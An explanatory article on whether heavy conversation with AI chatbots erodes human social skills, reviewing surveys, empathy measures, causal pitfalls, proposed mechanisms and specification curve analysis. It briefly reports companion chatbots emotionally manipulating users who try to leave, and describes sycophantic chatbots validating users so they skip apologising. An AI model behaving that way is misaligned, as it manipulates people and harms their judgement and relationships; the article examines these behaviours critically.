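# Does heavy conversation with AI erode human social skills?

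## What the claim says and how social skill is measured

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made them popular. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are among the best known. An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People use assistants mainly to look things up, write, do homework and get advice, but sometimes for company.

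Some psychologists fear that people who talk to AI chatbots a great deal will become worse at dealing with other people. In a May 2026 poll of US adults for Elon University, 69% thought AI would weaken the bonds between people at least somewhat (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). But when Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 US adults whether chatbots helped or hurt their own relationships, the most common answer was neither. Neither poll can show whether anyone's social skills have changed, which would require a more precise claim and a way to measure those skills.

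### The claim and four others close to it

The testable claim is that spending a lot of time talking with AI leaves a person worse at dealing with people than spending that time some other way would.

The effect of talking to an AI depends heavily on what the conversation replaces, which is easy to overlook. An hour with Replika might replace an hour with a friend, but it might equally replace an hour of television. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. About six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely. For them, the realistic alternative to talking to a chatbot on a lonely evening is scrolling through TikTok, and it is hard to see how that swap would reduce their practice with people.

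The word "ability" also matters, because people often confuse this claim with four others: that AI makes people lonelier, less happy, or dependent on it, or that it reduces the time they spend with others. All four could be true without anyone's social skills changing. A student who has just moved to a new city can be lonely but socially skilled, and many tactless people are happy.

Surveys mostly measure things related to social skill, such as loneliness, happiness and dependence on AI, rather than social skill itself. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media use, covered all three in *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Among children who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average,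 and children who never used AI rated theirs at 8.5. Of the daily users, 42% said a month without AI would be hard.

None of this shows whether a child can join a game or make up after a quarrel. The survey's closest measure of social skill is a question about how hard it is to make friends. Of the AI users who found it very or pretty hard, 47% had practised conversations or social skills with AI, compared with 37% of those who did not find it hard at all. AI may make friendship harder, or children who struggle to make friends may be more likely to turn to AI for help. Common Sense Media gives a similar warning about its loneliness figures, saying that a single survey cannot show which came first or whether something else caused both.

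Spending less time with people, which researchers call displacement, is the related idea most easily confused with losing social skill, because it could cause that loss. But someone who sees friends half as often may be just as good with them when they meet. It is also unclear how much displacement happens. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Imagining the Digital Future Center survey of US adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, found that 59% would rather talk with friends and family than with AI, while 11% preferred AI. Only 6% said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with other people. In the Gallup survey, around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, and Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether AI companionship was adding to human relationships or replacing them.

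### Who talks to AI, how much and what for

Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that about half of US adults use no chatbot at all. Roughly a quarter use one every day, including 12% who do so several times a day and 4% "almost constantly". Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports that daily use is about as common at ages 30 to 49 (34%) as at ages 18 to 29 (31%), but only 7% among those 65 and over. Rainie and Anderson found much higher use overall, with 65% of adults saying they had used a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) in the past week. This conflicts with the finding that only about half of adults use chatbots at all. Differences in wording and sampling presumably explain most of the gap, which is a reason to treat all such percentages as rough.

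The newest figures for children come from Common Sense Media's October 2026 survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. According to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 65% had ever used AI in their free time, including 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. Weekly use was lower, at 47% of teenagers and 26% of those aged 9 to 12. Children who had used AI the day before the survey had spent about an hour on it. Only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoyed it a lot, and only 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without.

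"Has used AI" includes a child who once asked ChatGPT for a joke, but the claim is about people who converse with AI heavily. Purpose matters as much as frequency, and most use is for tasks. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information and 38% of employed adults use them at work. Common Sense Media found that 21% of children who use AI use it for schoolwork every day, and 5% discuss their feelings or personal problems with it every day. Since 86% of the children used AI in some form, that 5% is about 4% of all children. This is probably the closest published figure to a count of children whose AI use is both frequent and personal.

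Sorting people by product would not help much. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of Replika and ChatGPT users, found people using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. Researchers therefore have to ask about purposes, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) asked teenagers about specific activities, such as casual conversation. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) asked about "AI companions", a term it first defined for respondents. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 pupils by the JED Foundation, a mental-health charity, that grouped companionship with use in moments of stress.

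| Source | People | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | US ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Pew Research Center | US ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | Casual conversation | 16% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Any of seven purposes, including entertainment | 27% |
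| Gault, on Gallup's survey | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Use as a companion | 33% |
| NPR, on the JED survey | US pupils aged 9–17 | Schoolwork and also company or help with distress | Nearly two-thirds |
| Common Sense Media | US ages 13–17, 2025 | Any use of "AI companions" | Nearly three-quarters |

Some of this range comes from differences in definition. Of the 27% of adult internet users whom the Elon University survey counted as companion users, two-thirds had used AI to entertain themselves and only 20% had used it for companionship when lonely. That 20% amounts to about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%. The two organisations seem to agree on how many adults use chatbots for company but to differ on who counts as a companion user. The often-quoted three-quarters figure for teenagers rests on a similarly broad definition. Its wording, reproduced in slides by Michael Robb,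 excluded homework helpers but included chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind", and a teenager who had done that once would count.

### Social competence and the three kinds of empathy

Social competence is the ability to deal effectively with other people, which includes reading them, taking turns, disagreeing with them and making up afterwards. It also includes empathy, a word that covers three different things. Suppose a friend has failed a driving test and says she is fine. Cognitive empathy is working out that she is humiliated. Affective empathy is feeling some of that humiliation yourself. Expressed empathy is responding in a way that makes her feel understood.

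A confidence trickster may have plenty of cognitive empathy but no affective (emotional) empathy, and someone who feels another person's distress strongly may still respond by talking about himself. Social competence also includes skills that are hardly empathy, such as knowing when to stop talking or how to refuse an invitation. Some statistical evidence supports treating these abilities as separate. *The latent structure of cognitive and emotional empathy in individuals with autism* analysed questionnaires and tests from autistic people, parents and a comparison group to find which answers rose and fell together. Cognitive empathy, emotional empathy, social skills and test performance formed four separate clusters.

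Long practice with a chatbot might affect one of these abilities but not the others, so a study that measured only how well people recognize emotions could miss a loss of patience in arguments.

### Five ways to measure them

The easiest way to measure social skill is to ask people about themselves. On the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a standard self-report scale, people rate how well a series of statements describes them. Its four parts cover taking another person's perspective, feeling concern for others, imagining oneself in the place of fictional characters, and becoming distressed at other people's distress. *Online Assessment of Social Cognition in a Population of Gamers and Gamblers* used a French version with answers from 1 to 7. Other questionnaires cover social skill more directly, with items such as "I find it hard to know what to do in a social situation".

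Other people can also rate a person's social skills. On the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, a short form that schools and clinics use widely, a parent or teacher marks whether it is not true, somewhat true or certainly true that a child is considerate of other people's feelings. Classmates can name the children they most like to play with. For adults, researchers can ask relatives or friends. In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, a study of people with brain damage, family members rated the participants on the same empathy questionnaire that the participants completed about themselves. A teacher has watched a child among other children for months, which a laboratory can't do. But teachers see children only at school, and they can mistake a quiet child for a competent one. A parent who worries about chatbots may also rate a heavy user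 harshly for that reason alone.

Tests of reading emotion have right answers. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, as the review *(State) empathy* describes it, participants see a photograph of a pair of eyes and choose one of four descriptions of the person's emotional state. The Multifaceted Empathy Test works in a similar way with photographs of people in emotionally charged situations. *Social cognition in borderline personality disorder* rates it as closer to real life than questionnaires or written tasks. But it still differs from real conversation, where people must read emotions without a list of four options and the other person can react to a wrong guess.

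Empathic accuracy tasks use a real person's account of their own thoughts and feelings instead of a photograph. In the psychologist William Ickes's version, two people talk while a camera records them. Afterwards, each person watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Their partner then watches the same recording, stopped at the same points, and writes a guess about what the person was thinking or feeling. Judges compare each guess with what the person wrote and give no points for a miss, one for a partial match and two for a good match. The task measures cognitive empathy in a fairly natural setting, but it depends on people reporting their own thoughts honestly.

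The last method is to watch people interact and code what they do. Researchers on marriage have long filmed couples discussing a standing disagreement for about fifteen minutes. Trained coders then mark each moment of behavior such as contempt, defensiveness or validation. A second coder independently codes some of the same recordings to check that both apply the categories the same way. For a study of AI use, the pair could be two strangers or two school friends, and the coders should not know which of them talks to chatbots. Of the five methods, this is the only one that directly records expressed empathy, turn-taking and making up after conflict. But it is slow and expensive, so large surveys seldom include it.

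### Self-rated empathy against performance

Large surveys use questionnaires instead, but people who call themselves empathic do barely better on the tests. Murphy and Lilienfeld pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants and compared self-reported cognitive empathy with performance on behavioural tasks. According to the scoping review *Measures of empathy and compassion*, the self-ratings accounted for only about 1% of the variation in performance, which corresponds to a correlation of about .10. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1, and squaring it gives the share of variation they have in common.

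Newer work points the same way for cognitive empathy. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* compared a questionnaire with the Multifaceted Empathy Test and found a correlation of −.06 between the cognitive scales, which is indistinguishable from zero. The affective scales correlated more strongly, at .31, but both are self-reports, because on the affective part of the test people report how strongly they feel for the person in the photograph.

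The low figure could mean that people are poor judges of their own empathy. *Regulating mirroring of emotions* gives two reasons to distrust the self-ratings: people are bad at assessing themselves, and they like to look good. It also mentions evidence that even a good mood can distort these ratings. This could be a problem for research on AI, because if pleasant chats with an AI companion improve people's mood, their self-rated empathy might rise while their ability stays the same.

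The tests may also contribute to the weak correlation between questionnaires and tasks. *Measures of empathy and compassion* acknowledges that the two might capture quite different things, and says that nobody knows how the laboratory tasks relate to behaviour in real settings. Random error in the measures also weakens any correlation, but probably not by enough to explain why this one is so low. If the questionnaire had a reliability of .8 and the task .6, both plausible values, correcting for the error would raise a correlation of .10 to only about .14.

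The tests also pick up things other than empathy. *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)* had people label natural rather than posed facial expressions. Their scores correlated at .37 with general cognitive ability, while self-reported cognitive empathy had a unique link of only .12 with performance. People can evidently do well on such a test partly because of their intelligence.

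If heavy AI users rated themselves as less empathic, that would mostly be evidence of how they see themselves. Finding no difference in self-ratings would be equally weak evidence that heavy use does not erode social skills. Ratings by people who know the user, or coded conversations, would be stronger evidence, and agreement between several methods would be stronger still.

### A small example with invented numbers

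Better measures do not show what caused a difference in scores. Suppose a researcher gives 200 fifteen-year-olds a test with 40 photographs. Half of the teenagers talk to a chatbot for at least an hour a day, and the other half hardly ever do. The heavy users get 27.5 photographs right on average, and the others get 28.5.

Whether a gap of one photograph is large depends on how much teenagers' scores vary. Suppose the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores around the average, is 5 photographs in each group. Dividing the gap by the SD gives a standardised effect of 0.2 SD, which the researcher can compare with results from a different test. The effect is small for any one person. If the researcher picks one teenager at random from each group, the light user will score higher about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. The same result is equivalent to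 a correlation of −.10 between heavy use and test score.

Now suppose that shy teenagers average 25.5 on the test and the rest average 30.5, however much they use chatbots. If 60 of the heavy users and 40 of the light users are shy, the heavy users will average 27.5 and the light users 28.5. This is the same gap as in the study, even though chatbot use has had no effect on the scores. Shyness here is a confounder, a third factor that influences both AI use and the outcome. The researcher could compare shy teenagers only with other shy teenagers, and the gap would disappear. But that works only for confounders that someone thought of and measured well.

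Reverse causation is another problem, because poor social skill may lead to heavy chatbot use. Teenagers who misread other people, for example, may have a miserable time at lunch and turn to a chatbot afterwards. Causation can also run both ways at once. The developmental psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary data suggest this is the case for chatbot use and poor mental health in young people. Testing teenagers' social skills before they start using chatbots would help, though some may already be drifting away from their friends by then.

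Randomisation deals with both problems. The researcher tosses a coin for each of the 200 teenagers to decide who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day over the next three months. Shyness, skill at reading faces and all the traits that nobody measured are then distributed between the two groups by chance. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would readily produce, the assignment caused the difference. With groups of this size, a gap of at least one photograph in either direction would turn up about one time in six even if the chatbot had no effect, so detecting small effects requires large studies.

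The coin flip also doesn't determine how the other hundred teenagers spend their hour. An experiment in which they spend it with friends could reach the opposite answer from one in which they watch videos, even if both are run honestly, because each compares chatbots with a different activity.

### Losing a skill, leaving it unused and never learning it

A person can also keep a skill but use it less. Someone who takes every grievance to ChatGPT may stop raising them with a partner, and the partner may well notice. The same person may still handle a disagreement as well as ever when the couple discusses one in a laboratory. The partner's ratings would then fall while performance in the coded conversation held steady. The couple would still be worse off, but a change of habit might fix this quickly, whereas a lost ability would have to be relearned. A study with only one kind of measure could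 not distinguish a lost skill from an unused one.

Deskilling here means either losing an ability or failing to develop it for lack of practice. A forty-year-old has already developed social skills, so the natural test is whether those skills get worse. A nine-year-old is still learning how to join a group or lose a game gracefully. If AI conversation did harm at that age, the child would probably still improve from year to year, only more slowly. A researcher who tested such children before and after a year of heavy chatbot use would see their scores go up, and could detect the harm only by comparing them with similar children who had not used chatbots heavily.

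## Why AI conversation might weaken social skill, or strengthen it

If talking to a chatbot makes someone worse with people, it must do so through some intermediate change, such as spending fewer evenings with friends or apologizing less often. Researchers and critics have proposed several such mechanisms, which differ in who would be harmed, how soon, and by which kind of chatbot. People who expect benefits propose mechanisms too, some of which start from the same conversations.

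### Less time with people

The simplest way AI conversation might weaken social skill is by displacing time with people. Users would get less practice and slowly get worse at dealing with others. Displacement doesn't depend on what the chatbot says, so it predicts the same harm from any solitary pastime that takes the same time away from people, such as watching television or playing the piano. If heavy chatbot users turned out to be less socially skilled than pianists who had given up as much time with friends, displacement could not explain the difference.

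Losing a little time with friends to AI conversation would probably do little to an adult's social skills. Someone who sees friends for eight hours a week instead of ten still gets plenty of practice, and presumably learns less from the last two hours than from the first two. A twelve-year-old who stops going out is more worrying.

The usual explanations for why people give up human company for a chatbot are that it satisfies their wish for company or spares them the unpredictability of others. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) adds that users stay to look after it. The paper cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" If this kind of guilt keeps people at home, users who feel responsible for their companion should see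 less of other people than users who get just as much comfort from it but feel no such duty. A companion that didn't pressure users to stay should not have this effect.

### Less practice at the hard parts

The number of hours someone spends with people is a crude measure of how much they practise social skills. A teenager might spend every lunchtime with friends and still discuss each quarrel with ChatGPT instead of talking it through with them. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, as De Freitas summarises it, one-third had chosen an AI companion over a real person for an important or serious conversation.

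The philosopher Shannon Vallor has explained why this might matter, starting with the case of soldiers. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) begins from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practising them. A person becomes honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first with an honest person as a guide, and learns whom to tell, when and how. Wanting to do the right thing isn't enough without this skill, which takes repetition, mistakes and correction from people who already have it. Vallor feared that officers who merely approve the decisions of autonomous weapons would get none of these, and so would never become competent to overrule the machine. She calls this kind of loss moral deskilling.

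*Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014) extends Vallor's argument to new media and social robots. One of its cases is the robot caregiver, which *Rituals and Machines* (2019) explains at length. Nurses learn to comfort patients by comforting them, so a robot that took over this work would leave them without that practice. But Vallor welcomes robots that take over specific exhausting tasks and leave human carers more time to care.

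The argument extends easily to chatbots. A chatbot doesn't get bored when it hears the same story five times, want to watch a different film, or need an apology. People who talk mostly to chatbots therefore get little practice in patience, compromise and making up, and those skills should suffer first. Their ability to explain themselves clearly may not suffer at all, because they still have to do that with a chatbot.

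Charles Ess, who writes on digital ethics, uses a separate term, "no-skilling", for what happens when people no longer have opportunities to acquire a skill. The term applies most obviously to children.

All of this assumes that AI conversation replaces practice that would otherwise have happened, which often isn't the case. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in Nautilus' *What’s Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), describes an 80-year-old with dementia who gets no visits from family and has no one willing to talk to them. A chatbot would listen for hours, even if the person kept repeating the same thing. It is hard to see what social practice this person would lose.

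The answer also depends on what AI conversation is compared with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts a companion as harmful if people are worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. A chatbot that fills an otherwise empty evening passes the first test, but it could fail the second if a better chatbot would have encouraged the user to ring a sister. One evening may also be too short a period to judge by. A student with no friends in October might have joined a choir by January out of loneliness, and a companion that eased the loneliness could remove the reason to join. So the practice argument is weakest for people whose isolation would have lasted anyway, and stronger for those who are only temporarily alone.

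Vallor herself says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question, and that the answer depends on how they use it. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. She also notes that people in the 1920s feared the telephone would isolate its users and ruin their capacity for moral interaction.

### What people come to expect of each other

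Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at MIT, objects to AI companions partly for reasons unrelated to social skill. She told Laine Perfas, in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (2026), that a chatbot deceives people simply by using the word "I", because nobody is there to care about them. This would be just as true if the chatbot had made its users better friends to other people, so no study of social skill could support or refute it.

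Turkle's argument about skill is mainly about vulnerability. Telling a friend something shameful is risky, since the friend may laugh or leave. In a report by the radio station WFDD, Turkle says that vulnerability is "where empathy is born", and that people who seek relationships without it forget this. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), she thinks chatbots make people less willing to feel vulnerable and less respectful of vulnerability in others. People who get used to confiding without risk would then avoid confiding when it is risky, and would miss conversations that might have taught them to understand each other. In *Artificial Intimacy*, a podcast episode named after her 2026 book, Turkle also says that constant support from AI makes it harder to have real relationships, which involve disagreement.

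Turkle also thinks chatbots change what people expect from each other. She told Hayes, in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (2026), that we start to "judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver". A friend who replies after four hours, and then mostly talks about her own bad day, may come to seem slow and self-absorbed, even though her behavior hasn't changed.

Bloom, who is generally much more favourable to AI companions, shares Turkle's concern here. He co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) with Inzlicht, Cameron and another colleague. In their own trials, ChatGPT did not tire of expressing empathy and did not seem to favour one ethnic or religious group over another. But they warn that people who become used to tireless empathy may think less of the restrained and conditional kind that humans offer. In the long run, this could worsen the loneliness they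 hope AI will relieve.

Raised expectations would first change what people want from others, and any loss of skill would come later, through lack of practice. The early sign would be heavy users rating an ordinary kind message from a friend lower than they did before they started using the chatbot.

One problem with this argument is that pets, as De Freitas points out, are also available and non-judgmental, yet few people worry that dog owners will find their friends disappointing. If chatbots are different, it is presumably because they answer in words and appear to understand, which brings them much closer to what a friend provides. Turkle's evidence in these interviews is also mostly what users have told her, which can show that some people feel this way, but not how many do or whether they felt the same before they used chatbots. People who already found their friends exhausting have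 an obvious reason to like a chatbot.

*Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* argues that people will stop both seeking empathy from each other and giving it. Asking a friend for sympathy is often an imposition, and the friend may offer unwelcome advice instead, whereas a chatbot is always available. But a friend who isn't asked loses a chance to practise giving empathy. Relatedly, Vallor's *Carebots and Caregivers* argues that giving care can have moral value for the caregiver. If friends do lose this practice, heavy AI use could weaken the social skills even of people who have never used a chatbot. Studies comparing users with non-users could miss this effect, because they would show little difference if both groups had got worse.

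### A chatbot that takes the user's side

Bloom worries most about flattery. He told Nautilus that people benefit from friends who disagree with them and don't listen to every story they tell. He thinks sycophantic AI could do real psychological damage, particularly to the young, because "without pushback, you don't get any better".

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than is warranted. Suppose a man forgets his girlfriend's birthday and tells a chatbot that she overreacted. The chatbot replies that he has had a stressful week and that his feelings are valid, so he goes home surer of himself and doesn't apologise. Inzlicht and colleagues imagine a worse case, in which an AI validates a person's wish to exploit those close to them.

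This mechanism would cause harm only with some chatbot designs. A chatbot that asked the man how his girlfriend had seen the day should not have this effect, and might do some good. Developers can also make a chatbot more or less agreeable between versions, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor. Displacement, by contrast, would do the same harm however good the chatbot's advice was.

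Unearned agreement could also work much faster than the other harmful mechanisms. One conversation might be enough to stop someone from apologising, and researchers have tested this in single-session experiments. But to erode the ability to apologise, rather than prevent one apology, the flattery would have to continue until the person no longer asked themselves whether they were at fault.

A chatbot should also be compared with the people a user might otherwise talk to. Bloom, discussing suicide and delusions, says we should ask whether self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, not whether they kill people at all. The same reasoning applies to quarrels, since the man's best friend, having heard only his side, might well have agreed with him too.

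### Habits learned on a machine

Another fear is that people will treat each other as they treat their chatbots. *Rituals and Machines* describes a version of this fear that predates ChatGPT, in which a child barks orders at Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and gets what she wants however rude she is. She comes to feel entitled to it and begins to speak to people the same way.

Whether habits formed with AI carry over to people depends on how humanlike the AI seems. Few people would expect swearing at a printer to lead to swearing at colleagues. De Freitas cites some evidence that people who see a companion as more humanlike report more effect on their dealings with humans. But good habits could carry over as well as bad ones. A user who says please to Claude and listens to its objections would presumably do the same with people, if habits carry over at all. People are also quite good at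 adapting their manners to the setting. Most children learn early that they can't talk to a grandmother the way they talk in the playground, and they may well learn to make the same distinction between chatbots and people.

### Leaving the words to AI

People can also use AI to handle parts of their relationships with other people. Someone who dreads telling his sister that he won't be at her wedding can ask ChatGPT to write the message, without having to work out what would hurt her or how to soften it. Inzlicht and colleagues compare this to satellite navigation, which may leave drivers less able to find their way around their own cities. They suggest that people who outsource empathy may become less capable of it.

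They also give the counterargument that AI might help people express empathy by offsetting their biases and limitations. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* likewise says it may help people write more supportive replies. Both views could be right, since the message to the sister may be better than anything he could have written, while his ability to write the next one unaided declines. To find out, a researcher would have to take the chatbot away and see what he writes or, better, what he says to her in person. Much probably depends on whether he questions the draft or merely sends it. Someone who only approves drafts is much like Vallor's officers, who have no way of learning to judge what they approve.

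The relationship may also suffer if the sister guesses that AI wrote the message, even though his skills are intact. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) starts from the finding that people value an empathic message less if they believe AI has edited it. It proposes that recipients learn something about closeness and future commitment from real empathy, and that they learn less from empathy that is automated or takes little effort.

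### How the same conversations might help

The argument that rehearsing with chatbots strengthens social skill relies on the same theory of skill as the argument that chatbots weaken it. Suppose a student is afraid to tell her flatmate to do the washing-up. She practises with a chatbot that plays the flatmate, hears that she apologised four times before getting to the point, and tries again. She gets the repetition, mistakes and correction that Vallor says skill requires, without involving the flatmate in her early attempts. In the survey De Freitas cites, 18% of teenagers had used AI companions to practise social interactions.

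If talking to AI works as rehearsal, the gains should be narrow. The student should get better at making requests, but not necessarily at listening. People with few safe chances to practise elsewhere should gain most. The gains should also depend heavily on the quality of the feedback, so a chatbot that praised every attempt would teach little. Vallor sees some promise in this kind of use, and suggests that AI could give soldiers better feedback on their habits and decisions. But she doubts that simulations have enough "situational richness and moral gravity" to produce real virtue. In the real conversation, the flatmate may cry or bring up the rent, and the student will still have to live with her afterwards.

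This doubt is also a problem for critics who expect bad habits to carry over from AI conversation but not good ones. If talking to a machine is too unlike real life to teach tact, they need to explain why it would still teach rudeness. One possible explanation is that rudeness requires no sensitivity to the other person, so it may be easier to learn from a machine that has no feelings to hurt.

A chatbot might also improve social skill without teaching it, by making users more confident with people. Inzlicht and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more to a virtual agent than to a person because they worried less about being judged. Someone who has told a chatbot something difficult may feel more confident telling a friend. That confidence could lead to more contact with people, which provides practice. If so, time spent with people should rise before skill does. If users feel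 more confident but spend no more time with people, chatbot use isn't improving their skill in this way.

De Freitas's argument for benefits comes from attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. A good attachment figure serves as a safe haven by giving comfort in distress, and as a secure base by making a person feel safe enough to explore. A toddler uses his mother as a safe haven when he runs back to her after a fall, and as a secure base when he wanders off to explore the playground because she is nearby.

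An AI companion could easily comfort people without being a secure base. It might console a lonely man every evening and never bring him any closer to speaking to his neighbours. De Freitas has some evidence that companions can do more than comfort. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness-oriented companion came to feel more connected to their university than students who did not get it. But the comparison group received nothing, so a walking club might have worked as well, and feeling connected to a university is not a social skill. De Freitas calls the evidence for the secure base more tentative than the evidence for the other three markers of attachment he discusses. A companion that pleads with users not to leave also seems unlikely to serve as a secure base, which has to let people go.

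### What would count against each mechanism

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once. In the same classroom, a chatbot might help a shy girl practise joining a conversation and give a popular boy a way to avoid apologising. The class average might then show no effect, although both children had changed. It therefore matters who gains or loses, and when. Nobody has established how long any of these effects would take, so the time scales below are rough guesses based on how each mechanism is supposed to work.

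| Mechanism | Most at risk, or likeliest to benefit | Likely time scale | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Children and teenagers who would otherwise be with friends | Months to years | Skill falls even though time with people does not |
| Loss of practice | Children still learning to handle conflict | Years; unclear for adults | People who take their quarrels to AI handle filmed disagreements as well as similar people who do not |
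| Raised expectations | People who rely on AI for comfort | Weeks to months | Heavy users value ordinary support from friends as much as they did before |
| Unearned agreement | People who bring quarrels to a flattering chatbot | One conversation for a decision; months for a habit | Chatbots that challenge users do just as much harm |
| Habits carried over | Young children, and people who see the AI as humanlike | Weeks to months | People who become ruder to chatbots stay as polite to humans |
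| Leaving the wording to AI | People who send drafts unchanged | Months | They write and speak just as well when AI is unavailable |
| Rehearsal with feedback | Anxious or inexperienced people | Days to weeks | Improvement with the chatbot disappears with a real person |
| Confidence | People who avoid others out of fear | Weeks to months | Confidence rises but contact with people does not |
| Secure base | People without reliable support | Weeks to months | Users feel comforted but approach others no more often |

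## Social media surveys: small effects and many possible analyses

Anyone who wants to test these mechanisms will probably start with a survey, because surveys are cheap and several large ones already include questions about AI. Psychologists who studied smartphones and social media also started with surveys, then spent years arguing over what the answers meant. They argued mainly about well-being and depression rather than social skill, but most of the mistakes they accused each other of making would be just as easy to make in a survey about chatbots.

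In January 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford University reported that teenagers' use of digital technology had only a tiny association with their well-being, about as large as the association with eating potatoes. But the psychologist Jean Twenge points out in *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small* that another British group reported in the same month that girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media were three times as likely to be depressed as girls who did not use it. Both groups had analysed the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows children born in the UK around 2000.

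Twenge had warned about smartphones in a 2017 *Atlantic* article titled "Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?" After Orben and Przybylski's results came out, *Scientific American* published a reply titled "Social Media Has Not Destroyed a Generation." Yet the two findings from January 2019 can both be true, because Orben and Przybylski averaged over every kind of screen and over boys and girls, while the other figure describes girls who used social media very heavily.

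### How specification curve analysis works

To get a single result from a survey, a researcher must choose an outcome, a measure of social media use, the background factors to adjust for and the people to include. Often several options are equally reasonable. A researcher who tries a few and publishes the most striking result may be acting in good faith, but readers never see the other results. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed running and reporting all the reasonable analyses. They call each complete set of choices a specification.

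The first step is to list the choices. Suppose a researcher has a survey of 2,000 teenagers and wants to know whether those who talk to chatbots more are less socially skilled. The survey has five measures of social skill: two self-rated empathy scales, a parent's rating, a teacher's rating and a test of reading faces. It has four measures of use: hours per day, days per week, whether the teenager has an AI companion, and how often they discuss personal problems with AI. The researcher could adjust for nothing; for age, sex and family income; or for those three plus shyness. The sample could be all the teenagers or only those who have ever used a chatbot. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 specifications. The researcher should drop any that make no sense or duplicate others, and can run a random sample if the list is too long to run in full.

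The second step is to run all 120 analyses, sort the estimates from lowest to highest and plot them to produce the curve. Marks under each point show which choices produced it. If nearly all the estimates at the harmful end come from self-ratings, and those from the face-reading test cluster around zero, readers can see that the answer depends on the measure.

The third step is to test whether chance could explain the whole set of results. If chatbots had no effect, about 5% of the tests, or 6 of the 120, would still be statistically significant on average. But the 120 results all come from the same teenagers, so they tend to be correlated. If the heavy users in this sample happen to be unusually tactless, dozens of specifications may be significant. The researcher therefore needs to know how often chance alone would produce a whole curve like the real one.

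To find out, the researcher makes artificial data in which chatbot use has no effect. The researcher subtracts the estimated effect of use from each teenager's outcome, draws a new random sample of teenagers (some of them more than once), and runs all 120 specifications again. Suppose 30 of the real estimates were negative and significant. If 40 of 500 artificial datasets had at least 30 such estimates, the probability of getting that many by chance would be about 0.08, which is weak evidence of an effect.

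Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a well-known claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications, of which 1,704 pointed in the predicted direction but only 37 were significant. When they shuffled the names among the hurricanes, 425 of 500 shuffled datasets gave at least 37 significant results. The method can also support a finding. In an experiment that sent employers fictitious CVs, 85 of 90 specifications showed significantly fewer replies to applicants with distinctively Black names, and shuffling the names almost never produced anything similar.

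Researchers using the method must still decide which specifications to include. Simonsohn and colleagues say this takes expertise, and that experts will disagree. The argument over teenagers and screens was largely a disagreement about which specifications to include.

### What Orben and Przybylski found

*Improving Transparency*, Orben's thesis chapter based on the 2019 paper, describes the analysis in detail. The analysis covered 355,358 young people, mostly aged 12 to 18, in three surveys conducted between 2007 and 2016. About three-quarters came from Monitoring the Future, an American school survey. Another 74,814 came from the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, also American, and 11,872 from the Millennium Cohort Study.

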